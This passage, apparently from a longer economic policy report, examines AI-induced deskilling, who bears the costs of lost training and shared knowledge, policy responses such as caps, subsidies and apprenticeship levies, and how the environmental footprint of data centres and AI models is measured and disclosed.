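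A fall in unaided detection might also be a reasonable trade. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation" in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors may scan each image less closely because the AI is also scanning it, and concentrate more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

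Whether patients lose overall then depends on how often doctors use AI. Across 44 trials that Zhou cites, AI raised detection by 8 percentage points. If AI raises a doctor's detection rate from 28% to 36%, but her unaided rate drops to 22%, her patients do better on average as long as she uses AI in more than 43% of examinations. But the 8-point benefit is uncertain. Zhou's own hospital found no improvement with AI, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may overstate the benefit if participating doctors have become worse at working without it. In their reply to the letters, they describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for better trials.

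A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
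| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but their own skill did not measurably improve. They found growths at a higher rate after AI than before, mainly because the doctors who find more growths did most of the later examinations. The difference disappears once the analysis accounts for this. Some of these doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small gain or loss in skill. A change as large as the one in Poland seems unlikely, though the two studies measured slightly different things.

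Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations and may have become used to waiting for it to mark a growth, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the effect could be a temporary lapse in attention that fades after doctors stop using AI. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in detection without AI, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

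There is even less evidence from other professions. Margondai and colleagues cite research on pilots, which found that automation left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The problem resembles the one Bainbridge described, but findings about cockpit automation may not fully apply to chatbots. For software engineers, Margondai and colleagues found only industry data and workers' own reports on the loss of existing skills.

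Measuring a lasting loss of skill requires comparing how people perform when they lose AI after repeated use with how they would perform at the same point if they had never had it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this difference the "skilling effect". Few studies make this comparison, and neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study had a group of doctors who never used AI. Neither can therefore fully separate the effect of AI from that of time. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving AI to some workers and taking it away at randomly chosen dates, while others have it throughout or never get it. Of the 274 randomised trials of AI tools they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use.

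## Who bears the cost of lost skill

Even where AI weakens skill, much of the loss falls on the people who chose to use it, and that part is not an external cost.

| Who loses | How | External cost? |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Lower pay or fewer options later | No, but an internality if she misjudges it |
| Her employer | Worse work when the AI is unavailable | No, because it chose the AI |
| Later employers | Fewer trained people to hire | Possibly |
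| Clients | Mistakes that nobody catches | Only if they can't see the risk or claim damages |
| Everyone in the field | Less shared knowledge | Yes |

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats handing work to AI as a kind of borrowing. A user who looks ahead hands over work until the output she gains today equals what she will later lose from weaker skill. She hands over less if she is patient, or if she expects the AI to fail when she needs it. If she gives too little weight to the future, she hands over too much, but she still bears the loss herself. This mistake may be common, since the students in the Turkish school trial overestimated how much they had learned with AI.

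Employers also have some reason to preserve their workers' skills, because they lose money when staff can't cope without AI. Their clients may lose more. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake in one case in 1,000, and a skilled worker catches 90% of these mistakes while a deskilled one catches 60%. If each missed mistake costs a client $50,000, deskilling costs clients an average of $15 per case. A client who knows this will pay $15 less or go elsewhere, and a firm that must compensate clients will bear the $15 itself. The cost is external if clients can't judge the workers' skill and can't sue, or if the mistake injures a bystander. Legal liability would correct this external cost more precisely than a charge on every AI query.

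### Who pays for training

The case for an external cost to later employers depends on who pays for training. In *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), the economist Gary Becker argued that workers pay for general training, meaning training equally useful to other employers. If training costs $20,000 and raises a worker's output by $10,000 a year wherever she works, a firm that pays for it must raise her wage by $10,000 a year or lose her to a rival. The firm never gets its money back, so it will train her only if she accepts $20,000 less in wages while she learns. She has good reason to accept, since she gets the whole return.

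In Becker's model, if AI takes over juniors' routine work and the net cost of training rises to $30,000, no one other than the trainee is harmed. She compares the new cost with her future wages and decides whether to train.

Many firms do pay for general training, though. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained why in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1999). Changing jobs is hard, and rival employers can't easily tell how good a worker is, so training often raises her output more than it raises her wage. If her output rises by $10,000 a year and her wage by $6,000, her employer keeps the other $4,000 a year for as long as she stays.

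But this also means later employers gain from training they didn't pay for. If the skill lasts ten years and she stays for four, the firm that trained her gains $16,000, she gains $60,000 and later employers gain $24,000. The firm will train her if it costs $15,000. If AI raises the net cost to $25,000, the firm will stop unless she contributes at least $9,000. The training would still be worth $100,000 in total, but later employers, who would lose $24,000, have no say in the decision. Firms had too little reason to train even before AI, but AI can lead more of them to stop.

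Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) warns that if every firm in an industry stops hiring juniors, none will be able to recruit senior staff later. Only part of that is an external cost. A firm that loses its own future managers bears the cost of its own bad decision, but other employers also lose the people who would have trained there and moved on. Brookings cites payroll research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August 2026 the same researchers put the gap at 19%. These figures measure jobs, so the loss of training could be larger or smaller.

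### Keeping workers ready to take over

A firm that uses AI may still want skilled staff for the times when the AI fails. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model how much it will invest in them. The firm chooses *h*, the share of the work that passes through a person, from 0 to 1. If *α* is the AI's output, *s* the worker's output when she works alone and *δ* her influence on joint work, output is

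α + δh(s − α) when the AI works, and s when it fails.

The worker is less productive than the AI, so involving her reduces output today. It also changes her skill in the next period, which is

s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s),

where *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *φ* is how fast she learns and *γ* is how fast unused skill fades. Say the AI can complete 80 tasks out of 100 and the worker 50, and the AI fails a fifth of the time. With *δ* and *φ* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.3, values that Singh and colleagues use in one of their own illustrations, the firm faces this choice:

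| | AI works alone | Worker fully involved |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed when the AI works | 80 | 65 |
| Tasks completed when the AI fails | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 74 | 62 |
| Worker's skill in the next period | 43 | 52 |

To keep her skill at 50, the firm has to involve her in 75% of the work. If the AI fails only 5% of the time, the firm has to involve her in 92%, because she gets less practice at working alone. So as AI becomes more reliable, the firm has to spend more to maintain her skill, even though it needs that skill less often.

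A firm whose workers can't leave invests most in the least skilled, who are the cheapest to bring up to a useful standard. If workers can move, firms also use training to attract them, which leads firms to favour people whose skill is already close to the AI's. When workers care little about what a job will teach them, firms invest less in total than they would if nobody could leave, as Becker's argument predicts, but when workers care a lot, firms can invest more. In one simulation, two identical firms end up with one training its workers fully and the other training nobody. The second firm hires from the same pool and earns almost 4% more per worker.

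That free-riding is the clearest form of the external cost to later employers. But Singh and colleagues measure firms against a single employer that keeps its workers, not against what would be best for society, so their results can't be used to set a charge. The main model also assumes that firms pay the same wages, though the results hold when firms can offer bonuses.

### Learning from the best people

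Juniors can be worse off even if AI doesn't reduce the number of jobs for them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, considers tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that people pick up by working beside an expert and can't get from a manual. In Ide's model, each novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 novices and 100 experts, where an expert needs ten novices to run a project, the ten best experts hire all the novices. If AI then takes over half of the novices' tasks, each project needs only five novices, so the 20 best experts can run projects and total output rises immediately. But half the novices now learn from experts ranked 11th to 20th. If the top ten experts have an average skill of 100 and the next ten 80, the average skill of the next generation falls from 100 to 90,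 although every novice still has a job.

In Ide's model, a novice would pay to stay with a top expert, but she has no savings, and no bank will lend to her because it couldn't repossess what she learns. All she can offer is to work for little or no wage, and AI makes that work less valuable. The expert who buys the AI therefore ignores part of what the novice loses. This is a missing market of the kind that Greenwald and Stiglitz described, and Ide shows that it can leave present and future generations worse off overall.

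AI could also have the opposite effect. If it saves experts enough time to run three projects at once, the best will each train 15 novices instead of 10, and good practice will spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go.

AI may also do some of the teaching. Brookings describes a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which AI spread the best agents' tacit knowledge and raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled workers by 34%. Brookings argues that this works for questions someone has already answered, but much less well for an unusual illness or a new legal problem. That seems right for now, though the set of problems AI can help with keeps changing.

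### How shared knowledge could collapse

The broadest potential external cost is the loss of knowledge that a whole profession or society uses. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) divides knowledge into general and specific. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of her patient. The paper's model assumes that the specific knowledge is worthless without the general knowledge.

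When a doctor works through a hard case, her effort *e* teaches her about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. Her knowledge of the patient is

Y = Y₀ + λe + τ,

where *Y*₀ is what she knew at the start, *λ* is how much she learns from a unit of effort and *τ* is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The model measures accuracy as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. In the simplest version, her payoff is

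U = G(X)G(Y) − e^α/α.

Here *X* is the profession's general knowledge, and the function *G* converts precision into the chance of being right. The last term is the cost of effort, and *α*, a number above 1, sets how steeply it rises.

She keeps working until another unit of effort costs as much as it adds:

e^(α−1) = λG(X)g(Y),

where *g* is the slope of *G*. Better AI advice raises *Y*, and because *g* falls as *Y* rises, she puts in less effort. More general knowledge has the opposite effect, since it makes specific knowledge more useful. Her own contribution to general knowledge doesn't appear in the equation. It is so small compared with everyone else's that she ignores it.

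General knowledge in the next period, *X′*, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + μIe) + Σ².

*I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *μ* is how informative their effort is, and *Σ²* is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. If *X* is 4, everyone's combined effort adds 1 and *Σ²* is 0.05, then 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, or 1/4, so *X* stays at 4. If AI halves the effort, *X* falls to about 3.7. This makes effort less worthwhile, so it falls again.

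The long-run effect of better AI on general knowledge depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI lowers general knowledge gradually. If it is above 4, there is a tipping point. A profession that starts with enough general knowledge maintains it, and one that starts with too little loses it all. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed, and above a certain accuracy no amount is enough.

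### A simplified case

Suppose a treatment is worth $100 if it succeeds, and it succeeds only if the profession's general knowledge and the doctor's reading of the case are both right. General knowledge is right 80% of the time. A doctor without AI reads 40% of cases correctly at first glance. Studying a case takes $10 of effort and halves the chance of misreading it. General knowledge stays at 80% if every doctor studies their cases, but loses a fifth of its value each year if none do.

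| Accuracy before studying | Value without studying | Value with studying, after its cost | Doctor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no AI) | $32 | $46 | Studies |
| 70% (AI) | $56 | $58 | Studies |
| 90% (AI) | $72 | $66 | Doesn't study |

AI that is right 70% of the time raises the value of a case from $46 to $58 and does no harm. The threshold for harm is 75% accuracy. When AI is right 90% of the time, doctors stop studying. A case is worth $72 in the first year, but general knowledge then decays, and the value falls to $58 in the second year, $46 in the third and $37 in the fourth. A single doctor who keeps studying can't prevent this, and the benefit of studying shrinks each year.

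Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider having a regulator limit the precision of AI advice by adding random noise. In the example, capping accuracy just below 75% would hold the value of a case at almost $60. But a cap may come too late. After two years of AI with 90% accuracy, general knowledge has fallen to 51%, and doctors with AI capped at 70% will study only if general knowledge is at least 67%. The regulator would first have to ban the AI for four years, while doctors study again and general knowledge recovers to 68%. In their full model, Acemoglu and colleagues also derive a temporary ban followed by a permanent cap.

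The cap would have to be set quite accurately. In the full model, as the number of people who pool knowledge grows very large, the best level of AI precision approaches 1/α of the level that causes collapse. A tipping point exists only if α is below 1.25, so the best level is then more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator who allowed 25% too much precision would therefore cause the collapse the cap was meant to prevent.

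### A tax on use or a subsidy for learning

A tax on each use of AI would not have the same effect as a cap. With AI at 90% accuracy, a $10 tax lowers the doctor's payoff from $72 to $62 if she doesn't study and from $66 to $56 if she does, so she still doesn't study. Only a tax of more than $26 makes her give up the AI and return to studying, and then a case is worth $46, as it was before AI. A tax would work more like a cap if doctors bought accuracy in small increments, because a higher price would lead them to buy less of it.

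A subsidy for studying does better than either. If the government pays a doctor a little over $6 for each case she studies, she uses the AI and studies as well. General knowledge stays at 80%, and a case is worth $66, compared with less than $60 under the best cap. The subsidy is a transfer from taxpayers. A much larger one could be justified, since each case a doctor studies benefits other doctors by $76 over all future years, before discounting.

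Acemoglu and colleagues don't compare a cap with a subsidy for learning. Their regulator can suppress information but can't pay people to learn, so the analysis identifies the best cap without showing that a cap is the best policy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, says that other ways of reducing reliance on AI may also work. A subsidy is difficult because the government can't easily see who has studied. It can pay for something visible, such as a published case report or an exam passed without AI, but people will then aim for the report or the exam rather than for learning.

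The model also implies that better pooling of knowledge always helps, which supports paying for open databases and public forums. The design of AI tools may matter too. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning, while replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

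### Objections to the collapse model

Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only for private gain. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real societies include experienced people whose main work is to preserve knowledge and pass it on, and who keep doing so even when AI gives good advice. If the model includes them, knowledge can no longer fall to zero.

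General knowledge can still fall a long way, settling at 8% if a tenth of the doctors in the example always study. If Ide is right, AI could also reduce the supply of good experienced people. The objection is stronger if a few experts contribute much more than everyone else, as they probably do in many fields.

Giving people longer lives wouldn't remove the problem of lost skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds that people who look ahead put in more effort than short-sighted ones, but that their effort still falls as AI helps more. A doctor who plans her whole career carefully also has no more reason than a short-sighted one to consider how her skill benefits her colleagues.

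A more basic disagreement is over what people do when AI advice starts to fail. In the collapse model, they study even less, because studying is less worthwhile when there is less general knowledge. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves or copy from others and from an AI. In the simulation, easy copying makes the population better off in the long run only if people go back to learning for themselves when a copied answer fails. Programmers can do this because they find out quickly when code doesn't run, but it's harder for doctors to tell whether an answer was wrong, since a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway.

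Kallel and El Louadi point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) that the collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary a lot, because doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, while someone choosing a phone contract may stop thinking as soon as AI offers an answer.

The best evidence so far comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. This shows that people share less in public, but they may be doing the same reasoning in private chats or company documents. The model also predicts that AI advice will eventually get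 worse in fields where people stop contributing. There is no sign of that yet, though a decline in shared knowledge could take years to show.

Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Their main example is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. Newer examples came from mathematics in 2026. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in November. The proof settles how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers must grow with their size, and outside researchers have re-proved the faster method behind it. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that in October dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff produced a computer-checked version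 of a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period. Knowledge then never reaches zero, but it still falls as AI advice becomes more accurate. In the example with 90% accuracy, AI would have to contribute nearly two thirds as much as the doctors' studying did for people to be better off than without AI. AI may already contribute that much in parts of mathematics, where a computer can check each proof. In medicine, checking a new idea can take years of trials with patients. The case for an external cost is therefore stronger in fields where only experience can verify answers than in those where machines can.

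### Policies aimed at skill

Governments can pay for training directly. Large British employers pay an apprenticeship levy of 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million and can reclaim the money for approved training. A firm with a £10 million wage bill pays £35,000. The levy applies equally to firms that train workers and firms that poach them, so it reduces the advantage of poaching. The amount a firm owes doesn't depend on how much it uses AI.

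The British levy's record is poor, however. According to CIPD, a human resources professional body, 54% of the organisations that paid the levy admitted relabelling existing training as apprenticeships to get their money back. CIPD also lists a 41% fall in apprenticeship starts by people under 19 among the levy's unintended effects. The levy pays for courses but not wages. That is a particular weakness here because AI makes juniors more expensive to train mainly by making their routine work less valuable.

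The government has since moved money towards beginners. CIPD reports that in January 2026 it withdrew funding for most new master's-level apprentices over 22. The Learning and Work Institute proposes going further, by letting employers spend the levy more freely only if they also invest in apprenticeships for young people.

A subsidy for each new apprentice fits the theory more closely. The Fabian Society's *Levying Up* (2025) proposes £3,000 grants for apprenticeships in priority sectors. According to FE Week's *Labour think tank’s radical plan to tackle apprenticeship levy’s ‘abject failure’*, the society also considers £3,000 enough to persuade smaller firms to take on apprentices aged 16 to 25. However, employers it surveyed liked financial incentives less than its other proposals. Much of the money might go to firms that would have hired anyway. If 80 out of every 100 subsidised apprentices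 would have had places without the grant, the scheme spends £15,000 in grants for each additional apprentice. That could still be worthwhile if later employers gain as much as in the earlier example.

Requiring people to practise without AI suits jobs where failure could hurt clients or bystanders. Singh and colleagues list several ways to do it: AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before a trainee gets access to AI, and a rule that workers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The oil company Shell makes early-career staff frame a problem themselves before they use AI. Such rules also make people's effort less responsive to AI, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues cite minimum years of medical training as a protection against collapse.

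In the fallback example, unaided practice meant giving up 12 tasks out of every 100. A hospital may find that worthwhile, but a firm that uses AI to write product descriptions probably won't. Practice maintains the skill of the person who does it but doesn't necessarily add to what others know. A doctor who reads 50 scans without AI each month protects her own patients, but her colleagues elsewhere learn nothing from this unless she writes up the unusual ones.

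## How environmental costs are measured and disclosed

Charging for a cost requires measuring it. Data centres have electricity meters, so their environmental costs are easier to record than a loss of skill. But companies still have to decide which machines to count, how to divide the total among services and how much carbon to attribute to each kilowatt-hour. These choices can make one company's published figure many times another's, even when both report honestly.

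### Which machines and which emissions to count

The narrowest measurements include only the chips that run the model. Broader ones add the rest of the server, then the site's cooling and power equipment, and finally the manufacture of the hardware. Google's figure for its median prompt more than doubles when it includes the whole serving system instead of only the active chips. Vahdat and Dean say that no independent third party has verified their data.

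BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, is one of the few with a detailed published footprint for training. Şimşek's *Information is Physical* reports 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide from operation and over 50 tonnes when embodied emissions (those from making the hardware) are included. In the original study by Luccioni and colleagues, however, idle equipment accounted for more of the difference (14.6 tonnes) than manufacturing did (11.2 tonnes). A company that counts only active machines can therefore leave out a large part of its electricity use.

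The natural place to measure electricity for a charge is the meter at the edge of the data center, since its reading includes the power used by idle machines and cooling. Extending the charge to pollution from chip manufacturing makes sense only if the factory doesn't already pay for that pollution.

Training is harder to allocate. If training emits *T*, each response emits *u*, and the model gives *N* responses before its owner retires it, the average footprint of a response is

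u + T/N.

If training a model emits 20,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases and each response emits 1 gram, the average including training is 5 grams per response over 5 billion responses and 1.4 grams over 50 billion. Nobody knows the total number of responses until the developer retires the model, and a developer that lets anyone download its model never finds out. A corrective charge avoids this problem because it applies to the electricity when the company uses it to train the model.

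### Clean-power certificates and the local grid

Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of rules for corporate carbon accounting, companies report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based method multiplies a company's consumption by the average emissions per unit of electricity on the grid where it operates. The market-based method accounts for the company's power contracts and clean-energy certificates. Each certificate stands for one megawatt-hour of clean generation, and a generator can sell it separately from the power.

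Suppose a data centre uses 100,000 MWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. It then buys 98,000 certificates at $2 each from a dam built in 1965. Its market-based emissions fall to 800 tonnes, but the dam generates as much as before and the same gas plants run for the same hours, so the grid's emissions don't change.

At $190 a tonne, the data centre would owe $7.6 million on its location-based emissions but only $152,000 on its market-based ones. Under a market-based charge, it could therefore cut what it owes by more than $7.4 million by spending $196,000 on certificates.

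The rules also let companies match certificates to consumption over a whole year and across a wide area. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* gives the example of a building in California that covers its night-time use with certificates from daytime generation in Texas. The organisation has proposed counting certificates only if the clean power was generated in the same hour as the consumption, on a grid that could plausibly deliver it.

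The table compares three sources of certificates for the same data centre. The existing solar farms generate for ten hours a day. The new wind farm, which nobody would have built without the data centre's contract, covers 70% of the data centre's electricity use hour by hour. The wind farm replaces power whose emissions match the grid's average, and the grid is big enough that this average barely changes.

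| Source of 98,000 certificates | Location-based (tonnes) | Market-based, matched by year | Market-based, matched by hour | Change in the grid's emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old dam | 40,000 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Existing solar farms | 40,000 | 800 | 23,300 | 0 |
| New wind farm | 40,000 | 800 | 12,000 | −39,200 |

Location-based accounting gives the company no credit for the wind farm, while annual matching gives full credit for all three purchases. Hourly matching gives less credit for the solar certificates but still ranks the old dam above the new wind farm. GHG Protocol supports hourly matching because if many companies need clean power at night, the price of that power should rise and someone should build more of it. "Consequential" methods are designed to estimate the last column directly, but this requires judging what would have happened without the contract.

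Certificates can also leave some emissions unreported. Suppose the grid supplies 1 million MWh and emits 400,000 tonnes. The data centre reports 800 tonnes, and all other customers, using the grid's average rate, report 360,000. The remaining 39,200 tonnes go unreported because the data centre and the other customers both count the dam's output as clean power they used. The proposed revision would make the other customers use a higher rate that excludes power already claimed.

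Companies have resisted the changes. Only 22% of all respondents and 12% of businesses strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Their main worries were that it would discourage clean energy purchases and be hard to administer. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported in July that a second consultation would follow later in the year and the new standard in 2027. GHG Protocol plans to phase in the standard's requirements over several years after that.

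Some organisations are moving sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*). Google already tracks some of its clean energy with hourly certificates (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

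### Reporting laws

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data centre reporting | Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy, water, waste heat, renewable energy | EU database, sometimes through a national scheme | Only national and EU totals |
| EU rating scheme (first labels due August 2027) | The same operators | Graded energy overhead and water use, plus other indicators | EU database | The label, but not all the data behind it |
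| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Known or estimated energy use of the model | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| California's SB 253 | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state | Company-wide emissions | A public reporting platform | Yes |
| Texas's SB 6 | Large new users of electricity | Backup generators and duplicate requests for power | Utilities and the grid operator | No general duty to publish |

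*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set up the EU database under the Energy Efficiency Directive. Data centre operators report each May on the previous calendar year. The directive also requires them to publish information themselves, except for trade secrets. But the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's data confidential.

Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, secured that clause, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap it as "unlawful" (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). Companies can reasonably argue that rivals could infer a site's capacity from its power use. A tax authority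 could still base a charge on confidential figures, as it does with income tax. Secrecy is a greater obstacle if disclosure is meant to let neighbours, customers and journalists put pressure on the operator.

The confidential data also appear to be incomplete. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) cites an unnamed Commission official who said only half of the data centres required to report in 2026 had done so.

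The European Commission adopted the data centre rating scheme on September 21, 2026, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the member states. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) explains the July draft, which grades two ratios from A to G. The first, power usage effectiveness, is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, and an A requires 1.15 or less. The second is litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, and an A requires 0.10 or less.

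Mereu objects that annual certificates would let a data centre that runs on coal or gas at night claim to be green. The July draft is a little better than that suggests, because it adds a separate indicator for clean power that is both new and matched in time. But its letter grades don't depend on the power source, so a data centre supplied entirely by coal could earn two As without buying any certificates.

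PUE also ignores how efficiently the computers work, a gap in the spring draft that Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised. Suppose a site uses 100 GWh for computing and 20 GWh for cooling and other overheads, for a PUE of 1.2. If new chips do the same work with 50 GWh and overheads fall to 15 GWh, total consumption drops from 120 to 65 GWh, but the PUE worsens to 1.3. Peters (2026), in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, sets out different objections from the tech trade group CCIA, and other critics note that uniform grades ignore differences in climate and water stress.

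The Commission is also working on minimum standards, which would bind operators instead of just grading them. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) says a consultation runs until December 14 and a legislative proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027.

None of these rules isolates AI, because a data centre's report doesn't separate chatbots from payroll software. The AI Act comes closer because its duty applies to individual models. It covers new general-purpose models from August 2025 and older ones from August 2027, but exempts most open-source models unless they pose systemic risks. Providers that don't know a model's energy use may estimate it from the computing resources the model used. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice covers the energy used in training, but a popular model may use most of its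 energy answering queries.

American rules are patchier. In March 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped defending its climate disclosure rule in court, having suspended it a year earlier. Companies covered by California's SB 253, passed in 2023, must start reporting emissions from their own operations and purchased electricity in 2026, and those of their suppliers and customers in 2027. These are totals for the whole company, so they would not separate Gemini's emissions from the rest of Google's. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have made data centres report their water use.

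### What AI companies publish

The fullest account by a major AI developer is the life-cycle study described in Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). The consultancy Carbone 4 carried it out with support from ADEME, the French government's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. It covers computing, cooling and the manufacture of hardware, and uses location-based emissions:

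| | Mistral Large 2, as of January 2025 | One 400-token response from Le Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes | 1.14 grams |
| Water consumed | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 millilitres |
| Minerals used up (antimony equivalent) | 660 kilograms | 0.16 milligrams |

The last row converts the metals and minerals into an equivalent amount of antimony, a scarce element, based on how fast the world is depleting each one.

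Mistral AI calls the first column the footprint of training but also says it applies "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear how much of it comes from training. The company proposes that developers publish the total for training and the figure per response, but would make it optional to disclose the split between training and use. It calls the study a first approximation, partly because there is no reliable inventory of what goes into making AI chips.

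Mistral's figure of 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent per response is 38 times Google's 0.03 grams per median prompt, but the two are not directly comparable. Google's figure is market-based, while Mistral's is location-based and includes hardware manufacturing. They also measured different models and answers of different lengths. Mistral did not publish the energy used per response, so outsiders can't work out how much each difference contributes.

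Other companies publish less. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain how OpenAI had measured it. Meta's documentation for its Llama 3.1 models (2024) gives training emissions of 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method, the same pattern as in the data centre example. Anthropic has not disclosed the energy use of Claude Fable 5.2, and xAI had not published a per-query figure by the end of 2025.

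Developers do have some standards to follow. Mistral used a French method for "frugal AI" together with international standards for life-cycle assessment. An international standard for software, ISO/IEC 21031 (2024), defines a score as

(E × I + M) / R,

where *E* is energy, *I* the carbon intensity of the electricity, *M* the software's share of emissions from making the hardware, and *R* a unit such as one response. Certificates don't lower the score, because *I* reflects the local grid. But each company chooses its own *R* and decides which systems to include, so scores from two companies may not be comparable. A common method would have to fix at least the length of the answer, the treatment of idle machines and the type of carbon accounting.

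### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Britain has required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions since 2013. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) found that affected companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies. The data come from plants under the EU's emissions cap, so some of the cuts may only have freed permits for other polluters.

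Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) found in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* that American power plants required to report their greenhouse gases cut emissions per unit of electricity by 7%. But companies that also owned exempt plants let emission rates rise there. An AI company could similarly move work from a country that publishes each site's emissions to one that doesn't.

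Labels can help consumers when they show costs that apply to the buyer. In *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?* (2016), Davis and Metcalf ran an online experiment in which Americans chose between air conditioners. Labels based on electricity prices and usage in the buyer's state didn't raise overall spending on efficiency, but people spent more where efficiency saved the most money and less elsewhere.

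An air conditioner's label, though, is about the buyer's own future bills, while a label on a chatbot would be about a few thousandths of a cent of harm to other people. Most users would probably ignore it. Disclosure is more likely to influence large customers, because a company that has to report its suppliers' emissions has a reason to compare AI providers. Public buyers could also favour smaller models, as Mistral AI suggests. The company found that a model ten times as large has roughly ten times the impact for the same number of tokens.

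Even if disclosure cut emissions by 8%, the effect would be small compared with the growth in data centre electricity use, which the IEA expects to nearly double by 2030. Disclosure may be more useful for providing the measurements needed for a charge or an emission limit.

### Accounts for culture and skill

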